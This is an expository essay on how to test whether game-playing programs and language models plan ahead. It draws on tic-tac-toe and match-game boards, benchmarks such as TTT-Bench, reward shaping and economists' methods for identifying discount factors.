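A program that breaks ties by a fixed order of cells makes the same move on both boards of a pair, because the same cells are free. That move is right on at most one of the boards, so the program can pass at most four of the eight versions. The program that tries the edges first passes four, and the one that takes the lowest-numbered cell passes one. A program that takes the centre whenever it is free passes none. A far-sighted player that has learned the position properly passes all eight.

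A tester should therefore count a board as passed only if the player finds the winning cell in all eight versions. A table with a separate entry for each version and a random order of moves in each has a 0.2⁸ chance of doing this, about 1 in 390,000. But some programs save space and training time by turning every position into a standard orientation before looking it up. Such a program has one entry for all eight versions, so it passes or fails them together, and its chance of passing by luck is 1 in 5. The tester then needs several boards that are not rotations or reflections of each other.

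## What makes a board a good test of foresight

The forced win on tic-tac-toe comes on the third ply, so passing that test shows nothing about foresight over longer distances. Measuring how far ahead a player looks requires boards of different depths. Suppose a player searches k plies ahead, counts a win as 1, a loss as −1 and anything unfinished as 0, and breaks ties at random. It passes every board that k plies are enough to settle and guesses on the deeper ones. Real players can fail a board for other reasons, so testing them on boards of increasing depth gives only a lower bound on their foresight. A player can act on consequences at least as far away as those on the deepest boards it passes reliably.

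### Graded depth

The pile of matches gives a convenient set of graded boards, because every pile size that isn't a multiple of three has one correct move.

| Matches left | Correct move | Ply on which the win comes | Plies of search needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | take two | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | take one | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | take two | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | take one | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | take two | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | take one | 7 | 6 |
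| 11 | take two | 7 | 7 |
| 13 | take one | 9 | 8 |
| 14 | take two | 9 | 9 |

The last two columns differ in every other row. With four matches left, the win comes on ply three, but taking two matches loses on ply two. A player that searches two plies avoids that loss and so makes the winning move without finding the win. The depth of a board is therefore the number of plies needed either to find the win or to find that every other move loses, whichever is smaller. On the fork board, where X's only winning move was cell 4, three of the wrong moves draw. A player can't rule those out by finding a loss, so that board needs the full three plies.

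A tester can also require the player to play out the whole win. This helps on deeper boards but not on the fork board, where a γ = 0 player that happens to choose the fork then completes a line for the immediate reward. Starting from 14 matches, a γ = 0 player has to guess correctly four times in a row before it reaches an immediate win, so it succeeds one time in 16 against perfect play. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) applies this idea to language models playing Chinese chess. In one game, Qwen 3.7 Max worked out a five-ply checkmate with a rook sacrifice before its first move, and the game followed that line exactly. In another position, DeepSeek V4 Pro worked through a three-ply line and won, while Kimi K2.5 moved without calculating ahead and lost. These are single examples, so they don't show how often each model succeeds.

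Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TTT-Bench*, built a larger graded test, with 412 questions on four games like tic-tac-toe. They gave it to large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A program generated the positions and sorted them into three types:

- **Win**: the player can win at once, which takes one ply to see.
- **Blocked**: the player can't win at once and has to stop the opponent from winning on the next move, which takes two plies.
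- **Fork**: neither applies, and the player can make a fork, which takes three plies.

QwQ-32B had the best overall score on ordinary tic-tac-toe among the models that answered each question 16 times. These are the percentages of its answers that were correct:

| Game | Win | Blocked | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tic-tac-toe | 98 | 96 | 82 |
| Two tic-tac-toe boards that share a column | 96 | 96 | 51 |
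| Five-by-five grid, where four marks in a small square win | 76 | 91 | 37 |
| Two joined cubes, where four marks on one face win | 63 | 72 | 50 |

Fork questions were the hardest in the first three games, and most of the other models showed the same pattern. The cube game was the exception, with low scores on every question type. Even the 37 per cent on the five-by-five grid is far above guessing, since those questions leave 18 or 19 empty points to choose from. A player that always looked only two plies ahead would have scored at chance level, so QwQ-32B evidently could find forks, but not reliably. Depth can't explain the whole drop. A fork takes three plies on either one or two tic-tac-toe boards, but the score fell from 82 per cent on one board to 51 per cent on two, where the game was unfamiliar.

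The scores also depend on the answer key, which accepts only moves that make a fork immediately. In the benchmark's own example of ordinary tic-tac-toe, X is to move here:

```
X  O  O
4  5  6
7  X  9
```

The key accepts only 7 and 9, which each make a fork, but cell 4 also forces a win. X at 4 threatens to win at 7, so O has to play there, and O then threatens to win at 5. X blocks at 5 and now threatens to win at both 6 and 9. This win takes five plies instead of three, but a player with γ = 1 has no reason to prefer the faster win. The key can therefore mark a far-sighted player's optimal move as a mistake. Labels from the full game tree avoid this problem.

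The TTT-Bench scores are for models from 2025. The two best-known, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, got 89 and 80 per cent on ordinary tic-tac-toe with one answer per question. Newer models are much stronger at this sort of task. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved well over half of the chess puzzles on every theme, including forks and forced mates in two moves.

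Some networks pass deep boards without searching, as the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues did. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw the best move on a picture of the board. It found the best move in 56 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles outside its training data, compared with 5.5 per cent for random legal moves. In one puzzle, it played a rook sacrifice that forces checkmate in three moves. In Connect Four, it made a move that kept a forced win in 68 per cent of positions, and in 76 per cent when the researchers took its preferred move after the first step of drawing.

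Some of these boards are also easier than their depth suggests. A simple rule that considers only one move kept the win in 60 per cent of the Connect Four positions. A long forced win can contain many moves that need no foresight, so a tester has to find out which boards have such wins.

### When random games give the answer

One cheap way to choose a move is to try each legal move, play many games from there with both sides moving at random, and pick the move with the best average result. A player that does this needs no plan and doesn't work out any replies. It could have stored the averages in a table long before. It solves the match game surprisingly well:

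| Matches left | Chance of winning after the correct move, if both sides then play at random | Chance after the other move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 7 | 59.4% | 43.8% |
| 8 | 59.4% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| 11 | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| 13 | 50.54% | 48.34% |
| 14 | 50.54% | 50.56% |

The player makes the correct move from every pile up to 13, where the win is nine plies away and a search would need a depth of eight. It first chooses the wrong move at 14, by a margin of 0.02 percentage points. A tester who used only piles of up to 13 would therefore conclude that the player looks eight plies ahead, although it only averages the results of random games.

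Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that many standard benchmarks share this property. They built complete tables for 155 environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grid worlds. In all of these, an action in a given situation always has the same result. They used the tables to calculate the value of each action under random play. In 104 of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest value was optimal.

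The property also predicted which environments a popular learning algorithm, PPO, could solve. It held in 80 of the 95 environments where PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO failed. Good play in most of these environments is therefore weak evidence that the learner can plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty, which they call the effective horizon. It comes from a simple algorithm:

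1. From the current situation, list every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play m games to the end at random and average their returns.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence, and repeat from the next situation.

The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Here A is the number of actions available at each step, k is the number of steps of real planning, and m is the number of random games, which the logarithm converts into steps. With four actions, k = 1 and 256 games per action, the effective horizon is 1 + log₄ 256 = 5. In the match game, k can stay at 1 up to a pile of 13, but m has to grow because the difference between the two averages shrinks from 25 percentage points at four matches to about 2 at eleven.

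A late reward doesn't by itself make the effective horizon long. Laidlaw and colleagues compare two problems in which the learner receives no reward until the end. In one, the reward grows with the number of correct actions. Random games with more correct actions score higher, so averaging their scores shows which action is right at each step, and the effective horizon barely depends on the problem's length. In the other, only one exact sequence of actions is rewarded, so almost every random game scores 0 and the effective horizon is about as long as the problem. The effective horizon is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*.

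The effect persists when the environment involves chance. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, changed the 155 environments so that the previous action had a 25 per cent chance of repeating at each step. In more than half of them, choosing the action with the best average return under random play still earned at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. In many others, two to five steps of planning were enough to reach that level.

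He, Ye and colleagues (2025) proved in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* that the method always works for one class of problems. Each action must always have the same result, no two sequences of actions may lead to the same situation, and the only reward must be a fixed positive amount for success at the end. The average reward under random play is then proportional to the chance that random play succeeds. This average is above 0 exactly when success is still possible, so a player that always takes the action with the highest average never enters a dead end while a way to succeed remains.

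This argument fails when there is an opponent. A move can have a good average because the opponent blunders in many of the random games, even though a competent opponent would punish it. These averages also undervalue forced wins, because the player sometimes fails to complete them in random play. To show how much this matters, the table gives the value of each of X's moves on the fork board in three versions of the calculation. In the second, γ is 0.9 and a step runs from one of X's turns to the next. In the third, X chooses its next move by the averages of random play, and everything else is random.

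| X's move | Random play, γ = 1 | Random play, γ = 0.9 | One more chosen move, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the fork) | 1/2 | 0.435 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0.42 | 7/8 |
| 7 | 1/2 | 0.42 | 7/8 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 0.27 | 1/2 |
| 3 | −1/6 | −0.165 | 1/8 |

Without discounting, the fork has the same average score as cells 5 and 7. After the fork, X wins two thirds of the random games and loses one sixth. After cell 5 or 7, X wins seven twelfths and loses one twelfth. A player that picks the move with the best average score and breaks ties at random therefore fails this board two times in three. That makes the board a better test than a pile of 13 matches, which the same player always passes.

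But the tie holds only at γ = 1. The fork's wins come sooner, so the fork has the highest average for any γ between 0 and 1, and a player that follows the averages always passes the test. A little planning also breaks the tie, as the last column shows.

One of TTT-Bench's fork questions does better on this count. With the marks swapped so that X is to move, the board is

```
O  X  O
O  5  6
X  8  9
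```

and only cell 8 makes a fork. Under random play, cells 5, 8 and 9 all have an average of 1/3. If a step runs from one of X's turns to the next, the tie holds for every γ above 0, because no game lasts beyond X's next turn and O's reply to it. A player that follows the averages fails this board two times in three whatever its γ. Mishra and colleagues found that most of the models that they show for this question chose cell 5, one of the other two cells in the tie. They explain the choice as an attempt to stop the opponent from making a fork.

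A tester can run this check on any board small enough to calculate and drop the ones that random play solves. For larger games, research on search methods suggests looking for positions with traps. UCT, for example, estimates the value of a move by sampling continuations, with more samples for promising moves. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that UCT does badly at chess compared with a shallow search of every continuation, because it falls into traps that are common even in games between grandmasters. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes "shallow traps" as positions that a fairly short analysis proves to be won for the opponent. When the natural-looking move leads into such a trap, averaging sampled continuations is likely to give the wrong answer, so the board requires real analysis.

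### What the myopic player would prefer

Depth and resistance to random play both concern how hard it is to find the right move. A board also differs from others in what a γ = 0 player wants to do on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three classes of situation:

- **Opposed**: the choice that is best for the next reward is wrong in the long run.
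- **Indifferent** (they call it "orthogonal"): the next reward is the same either way, so a γ = 0 player may or may not make the far-sighted choice.
- **Compatible**: the choice that is best for the next reward is also best in the long run.

A board with an immediate win is compatible, meaning the correct move is also the best one for a myopic player, so every competent player passes. A board that requires a block is compatible if the loss counts in the player's own step. If the loss counts one step later, the board is indifferent, meaning all moves are equally good to a myopic player. Forced-win boards are also indifferent when the only reward comes at the end of the game. A myopic player can pass an indifferent board through luck or a tie-breaking habit, so the tester has to rule out both.

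Opposed situations give stronger evidence. If a learner has settled on the choice with the best immediate reward, it fails every time instead of four times in five. They also give information about the size of γ, which the fork board can't do. Krueger and colleagues built a small one by having an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on its choice one step earlier:

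| Previous choice | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives 1/2 more at the current step, whichever row applies. Cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward. Giving up 1/2 now for 1 later is worthwhile if γ is above 1/2, so an agent with γ = 0.3 should defect and one with γ = 0.7 should cooperate. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

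Krueger and colleagues tested whether agents trained with γ = 0 would defect. They wanted the agents to defect, because they were looking for ways to keep a learner from influencing its own future situation. Their basic learners adjusted their probability of defecting according to the immediate reward, and almost all of them learned to defect.

Adding population-based training changed the result. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it overwrites the weakest 20 per cent with copies of the strongest 20 per cent and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Every learner still had γ = 0, but with large populations and short intervals the agents often ended up cooperating more than they defected.

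Krueger and colleagues propose that the selection step can work over a longer period than any single learner does, so it favours learners that have kept their own future rewards high. They tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer procedure that maximised the sum of the rewards over the last few steps. Cooperation appeared only when the sum covered more than one step.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when selection happened after every step. This is because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it tends to receive the benefit of that earlier choice when learners are compared. Selection then rewards cooperation without anyone calculating its future benefit.

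Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment mostly removed the effect, because the benefit of one learner's cooperation then went to the next learner to arrive. In a few of the settings with small populations and short intervals, learners still cooperated in up to about 20 per cent of their choices.

Q-learning cooperated even without a population. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, so with γ = 0 it should learn that defecting brings a higher reward. In three of five runs, however, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It received no information about its previous choice, so it had to average each column of the table. Because it often repeated the same choice many times in a row, its records of defecting were mostly from the row where it had just defected (−1/2), and its records of cooperating were mostly from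 the row where it had just cooperated (0). The two estimates stayed close, and the agent went on cooperating.

This finding is fragile. Krueger and colleagues had to start the agent with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and a previous choice of cooperation. Without these, the agent always learned to defect. With them, 10 of 30 runs cooperated most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The finding still shows that a learner whose γ is 0 can make a far-sighted choice in an opposed situation, provided it can't see everything that affects its reward. In a board game with full information, where the position includes everything relevant, the same confusion shouldn't arise.

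### Boards with a tempting wrong move

Tic-tac-toe scored by win, draw and loss gives no reward before the game ends, so a tester can't set up an opposed board without changing the rewards. Other games can give rewards during play. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents small video games that use such rewards to tempt players. It defines a greed trap as a small early reward that puts a larger later one out of reach. In one of the games, *SisterSaviour*, the player can kill a hostage for 2 points or rescue one for 1 point. A player that rescues all three hostages gains the power to defeat the enemies, who are worth 14 points each. A player that kills them has more points at first but then loses. All the game-playing programs tested fell for several of the traps, but different programs fell for different ones.

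Chess is a natural test of foresight because some wins begin with a sacrifice. In one puzzle, White could capture an undefended rook. The image generator from Razlighi and colleagues instead offered its queen on two consecutive moves, then gave checkmate with a rook. On 1,001 puzzles with a sacrifice, a version of the model that draws several moves ahead as a video found the best move 48 per cent of the time. Copying the move from the most similar training position worked 16 per cent of the time, so memory alone doesn't explain the result. Razlighi and colleagues also changed single pieces so that a different move became best. The version that draws a single move found the new best move 40 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for copying. Such pairs of nearly identical boards are useful for testing foresight because a player that has memorised one answer will give it on both.

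Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, measured how often players resist a temptation over a whole series of games. They used Four in a Row, which has the same rules as Connect Four, a six-by-six version of Othello, and a game in which the player traps a cat by placing walls. For each game they defined a greedy move g, the one that an inexperienced player might find attractive:

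- In Othello, players capture discs by enclosing them and flip them to their own colour. The greedy move flips the most discs at once. It often leaves the player with fewer legal moves later.
- In Four in a Row, the greedy move extends the player's longest line or blocks the opponent's longest one, whichever is longer.

They scored every legal move a in a position s with an evaluator V(s, a). For Four in a Row this was a program that solves the game exactly. For Othello it was a five-ply search that also counted the quality of the squares and the number of legal moves on each side. The first measure, Greedy Value Difference, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and compares the player's move with the greedy one:

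P(a) = exp(V(s, a)/τₛ) / Σ exp(V(s, a′)/τₛ)

GVD = average of [P(player's move) − P(greedy move)]

The sum runs over all legal moves a′, and τₛ sets how strongly the shares favour the best move. Suppose τₛ = 1 and a position has three legal moves with scores of 2, 0 and −1, where the greedy move scores 0. The shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Playing the best move contributes 0.73 to the average, the greedy move 0, and the worst move about −0.07.

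The second measure, Greedy Trap Avoidance, uses only positions where the greedy move is clearly bad, meaning that the best move's score exceeds its score by at least a fixed threshold (1 in Four in a Row and 5 in Othello):

GTA = share of these positions in which V(s, player's move) > V(s, greedy move)

GTA is easy to interpret, but a player can easily pass it by luck. In the example, a player that moves at random makes a better move than the greedy one a third of the time. If the greedy move were the worst of five, a random player would avoid it four times in five. GTA can therefore identify a player that always makes the greedy move, which would score 0, but it can't distinguish a far-sighted player from a guesser unless the tester also reports what a guesser would score.

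A stricter measure in the same study, critical-position quality, is how often a player finds the best move in positions where that move is much better than the alternatives. By this measure, 11 of the 12 people who played Four in a Row improved between their first three games and their last three, as did 10 of the 11 who played Othello. If each person's improvement were a coin flip, each of these results would be matched or beaten less than 1 per cent of the time. There is weaker evidence that the Othello players improved by learning to keep more legal moves than their opponent. Seven of the 11 got better at this, which coin flips would match or beat about 27 per cent of the time. The participants, who included master's and doctoral students, reported no recent experience with the games.

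The players' game results hardly changed. The median player won none of the first ten games of Four in a Row and one of the last ten, and won no Othello games at either stage. So the test boards revealed learning that did not show in the game results.

Guo and colleagues also tested four language agents that keep written notes on past games and revise their strategy. The agents' scores rose for short stretches and fell again, and the agents did not move steadily away from greedy choices. Their notes often described the right idea. In game 50 of Othello, one agent wrote that it should choose its move by working through concrete sequences and not by general rules, but a few turns later it had no legal move. In Four in a Row, another agent said its disc would complete a line of four, but the disc did not win the game. An agent that misjudges where its own disc will land can fail a tempting board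 even if it chooses moves only for the final result.

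## Why the same moves fit more than one objective

A player's moves depend on both its reward function and its discount factor, and a difference in one can cancel a difference in the other. A player with γ = 0 can therefore reliably pass every forced-win board if, for example, its reward for each move is the value of that move, as it was for the player at the pile of matches. The same construction works for any game.

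### Two players with the same moves

Suppose a far-sighted player, F, has γ = 0.9, receives the usual rewards for the final result, and always makes the move with the highest value. Suppose another player, M, has γ = 0 and receives F's value for each move as an immediate reward. M considers only its next reward, but F's best move always gives the largest one, so M and F choose alike in every position. Where F has a tie, M has the same tie.

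On the fork board, F's values are 0.9 for cell 4 (the only winning move), 0 for cells 5, 7 and 8 (which draw), and −0.9 for cell 3 (which loses). F plays 4 because it leads to a win on F's next turn, while M plays 4 because it earns 0.9 immediately.

Showing the players more boards doesn't help tell them apart. F's values are the same in all eight orientations of a board, and M's rewards are copies of those values, so M also passes all eight and plays out the whole win. A tester with Böck's complete table for Connect Four could compare the two players in every legal position and find no difference.

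The foresight is in M's reward, and M itself gives no weight to later rewards. Whoever calculates those rewards must already have solved the game, so M would be a strange thing to build for a game that nobody can solve. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) raises the same problem for a related training method, which needs the solution of a task in order to help find it. Players of this kind also exist in practice. Trainers have rewarded language models one move at a time with a solver's labels, and MONA, a safety method, trains a system with γ = 0 on an overseer's approval of each step.

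M's rewards don't have to be values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a cruder reward, 1 for the move the observed player makes in a position and 0 for every other move. A player that maximises this reward one step at a time copies the observed player exactly. This works for any fixed rule of play, including one that loses every game.

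Perhaps the simpler explanation should win. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too, and measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument is short:

1. Start from any explanation of the moves, meaning a reward function together with a rule for turning rewards into moves.
2. A program that produces this explanation can also work out the moves themselves, with a few extra lines.
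3. With a few more lines, it can define a reward of 1 for each of those moves and add the instruction to maximise the next reward.

The one-step explanation is therefore never much longer than the simplest possible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about how to infer what people want, argue that a reasonable account of a person has to be long because it must record all of that person's biases, so preferring short explanations would lead to the wrong one.

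Simplicity is a more promising guide for game programs. F's objective fits on a few lines: three rewards, one discount factor and an instruction to maximise the return. The one-step explanation needs those lines plus a few more, so simplicity slightly favours F, by a margin that depends on the programming language.

### Adding a potential to the reward

M's reward replaces the original one, but a designer can get the same effect by adding to the original reward. The method for doing this comes from a practical problem. Learning is slow when rewards come only at the end, so designers like to add rewards for progress. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalised for driving away, so it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around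 its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which moves are best. The designer gives each position s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replaces the reward r of a move from s to s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The player gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. With γ = 1, these changes add up to zero if the player returns to the same position. For any γ, the first move adds γΦ(s′) and the second subtracts Φ(s′), which is discounted by γ because it comes a step later, so the two terms cancel. The same happens with every later pair of moves. If finished games have a potential of 0, only −Φ(s) is left, where s is the position in which the player started. That amount is the same whatever the player does next, so the ranking of its moves doesn't change. Ng and colleagues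 also showed that no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the best policy.

Now let the potential be V*(s), the value of s under the best possible play. For an opponent with fixed replies, r + γV*(s′) is the value of the move, so the new reward is the value of the move minus the value of the position. The best move scores 0 and every worse move scores less than 0. This is what happens on the fork board, where the position is worth 0.9 against a perfect opponent:

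| X's move | Reward for the final result only | F's value, paid to M | Reward with the potential V* added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5, 7 or 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

For cell 4, X's next position is worth 1, so the new reward is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. For cell 3, it is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) − 0.9 = −1.8. A player with γ = 0 that receives the rewards in the last column plays perfectly.

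A player with any other γ does the same. The most a player can earn on any move is 0, so nothing it earns later can make up for a penalty now. For this reward function, every discount factor from 0 to 1 leads to the same moves, so even a tester who knew the rewards exactly would learn nothing about γ from them.

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, describe the effect as shortening the planning horizon to one step. They also show that if the potential is an estimate that is wrong by ε, a one-step player can lose on the order of εγ/(1 − γ) compared with perfect play. A player that plans k steps ahead loses at most on the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying ε is 9 for one step and about 1.4 for five.

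Large errors in the value estimates can leave the best move on a single board unchanged. On the fork board, cell 4 leads to a position worth 1 and the drawing moves lead to positions worth 0. If the estimates are all wrong by less than 0.5, the one-step player still picks cell 4. So the γ = 0 player's rewards can be set without solving the game. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a small example in which halving the discount factor made an agent play myopically. With the same short horizon, the agent recovered the best policy when its reward included the values of a policy that moved at random. Random play was a poor policy there, but its values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal ones. The agent did not recover when its reward included a myopic policy's values instead.

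Watching a player learn doesn't reveal its reward either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the extra rewards with one that receives only the ordinary rewards but starts with the potential already included in its estimates. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of rules for choosing moves, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

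Reward changes other than potentials can also keep the best moves the same. On the fork board, a trainer could lower the reward for cell 3 to −5 and cell 4 would still be best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives the full set of such changes.

### The older result from economics

Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure people's patience. They often study people who choose repeatedly from a few options, where each choice affects later situations. In a well-known example from John Rust, Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses and had to decide when to replace their engines. If Zurcher replaces an engine early, he may be thinking ahead to breakdowns, or he may just find a worn engine expensive to run this month. The records include the mileage and the replacements, but not his costs or his patience.

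In the standard model, each option has a payoff now and an effect on the future. It also has a random part that the chooser sees and the researcher doesn't. The researcher knows how often people choose each option in each situation and wants to find the payoffs and the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, set out the negative result, which they credit to Rust's work of 1994 and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*. Pick any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1. Exactly one set of payoffs then reproduces all the observed choices, once the researcher fixes the payoff of one option at 0. (Choices reveal only differences between options, so one of them has to serve as the zero point.)

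A small example shows why. Suppose that 73 per cent of students take an optional course in the year before their last. From what students choose in their last year, a researcher works out that having taken the course makes that year worth 2 units more. In the standard model, the logarithm of the odds of taking the course equals the total advantage of taking it, and the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. So

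payoff of the course now + γ × 2 = 1

With γ = 0, the payoff is 1, and the students enjoy the course. With γ = 0.5, it is 0, so they don't mind the course and take it for its later benefit. With γ = 0.9, it is −0.8, and they put up with a course they dislike. All three accounts predict 73 per cent.

The proof follows the same steps for longer problems. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a version for problems with a fixed end. It first recovers the last period's payoffs from the choices made in that period, when there is no future left to consider. It then works backward one period at a time, subtracts the discounted future from the total, and calls the remainder the payoff. This version is the closest to board games, which also end. The opponent makes little difference because, once the other players'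 strategies are fixed, one player's problem is an ordinary problem for a single decision-maker, as Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*.

Machine-learning researchers study the same question under the name inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out a reward function from behaviour. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) connects the two fields. If the researcher knows the discount factor, the choices determine the reward function except for a potential of the kind Ng and colleagues described. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of play in the same game. Not knowing the discount factor is worse, because the choices then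 fit any value of it.

Many economists deal with this by assuming a value for the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values.

### Equal payoffs now, different futures

The usual solution is to compare situations that have equal immediate payoffs and differ only in their futures. If people choose differently in these situations, the future must matter to them. Abbring and Daljord call the assumption of equal payoffs an exclusion restriction.

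One of their examples is American drug insurance. In the data, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of their medicines while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510. Above $2,510 they paid the full cost, up to $5,726. A patient who has spent $2,400 pays the same for a prescription today as one who has spent $600. A myopic patient would cut back only after passing $2,510, while one who looks ahead would start earlier if the limit is close and enough of the year remains.

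The students can illustrate the calculation. Suppose a second group has the same payoff from the course now, but for them it makes the last year worth only 1 unit more, and 62 per cent of them take it. The logarithm of their odds is about 0.5. The first group's total advantage was 1 and its future benefit was 2. Since the payoffs now are equal, the whole difference between the groups comes from the future:

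γ = (1 − 0.5) / (2 − 1) = 0.5

A forced-win board is a comparison of this sort if the player's reward comes only at the end of the game. Abbring and Daljord let the two cases be options in the same situation, so one board is enough. On the fork board, cells 4 and 5 both have a payoff of 0 now, but cell 4 leads to a win and cell 5 to a draw, so only a player with γ above 0 has reason to prefer cell 4. In Abbring and Daljord's words, "only myopic preferences can explain a lack of choice response", provided the futures differ.

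A player that always makes its best move gives away only this one fact. A player that sometimes errs can give away more. Suppose it chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(value/0.25), and suppose a tester first shows it a board where one move wins at once and another leads to a draw. The odds of the win over the draw are e⁴, about 55 to 1. On the fork board, the odds of cell 4 over cell 5 would be roughly:

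| γ | Odds of cell 4 over cell 5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 37 to 1 |

The first board gives the size of the reward. The weight of the future, γ, is then the logarithm of the odds on the fork board divided by 4. (The table ignores the player's own later mistakes, which change the odds slightly.) *Determining consumers' discount rates with field studies* describes how economists worked in the same order with mobile phone customers who had moved to a new kind of price plan. They first used decisions in which the future didn't matter to infer what customers gain from calls, and then estimated a discount factor of 0.90 per week from decisions in which it did. At that rate, a benefit a year away counts for less than half a per cent of its size.

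The method relies on knowing the form of the player's randomness. Abbring and Daljord cite Norets and Tang for a warning that if researchers assume almost nothing about this randomness, any discount factor fits the choices again, even with strong assumptions about payoffs. A program that makes its best move 70 per cent of the time and otherwise moves at random has errors of a different form, and its error rate on the fork board is the same for every γ above 0.

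### Why more than one discount factor can remain

Abbring and Daljord showed that an exclusion restriction doesn't in general determine a unique discount factor, although economists had often assumed it did. The value of the future itself depends on the discount factor, so the equation for the discount factor can be nonlinear and have several solutions.

Suppose two moves in a game score the same now, but the first gains 1 extra point on the next step and loses 1 point on the step after that. With a discount factor of γ, the first move's advantage is γ − γ². If the player's errors imply an advantage of 0.16, γ could be 0.2 or 0.8. At 0.2 both later changes count for little, and at 0.8 both count for more but nearly cancel. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three situations and two options in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the choices exactly.

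Cancellation can also make a far-sighted player indifferent between the moves, just as a myopic player would be. If the later cost is 2 points, the advantage is γ − 2γ², which is 0 when γ is 0 and when γ is 0.5. A lack of preference therefore wouldn't prove myopia.

Abbring and Daljord prove that, apart from values very close to 1, only finitely many values of γ can remain. In a problem with a fixed end, the number can't exceed the number of periods left. Sometimes only one value fits. Replacing a bus engine resets its mileage to zero, so two buses with different histories have the same future from then on. The difference between them lasts one period, which makes the equation linear in γ. The fork board also allows only one value, because the win comes on the next turn and its advantage over a draw is γ × 1. A tester can also use several comparisons and keep only the values that fit them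 all. In the game with points, a second comparison in which the advantage is γ² = 0.64 would rule out 0.2 and leave 0.8.

Hao and colleagues replace the equal payoffs with weaker assumptions about the shape of the payoff function, such as that a farmer's profit from a crop rises with its market price. Some of these assumptions narrow the discount factor to a few possible values, and others to an interval. They applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023, using fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40 per cent of the time. Assuming only that payoffs rise with market profitability, they found a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. They also extend the method to games between firms, where they say nobody had formally analysed the question. There they assume, among other things, that a firm's payoff doesn't depend on which rival takes which action.

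Weaker assumptions of this sort don't help much in ruling out M. M's reward is the same on a rotated board and higher for a win than for a draw, because F's values have both properties, so assuming either one doesn't exclude M. To do that, a tester needs an assumption that separates immediate reward from future prospects.

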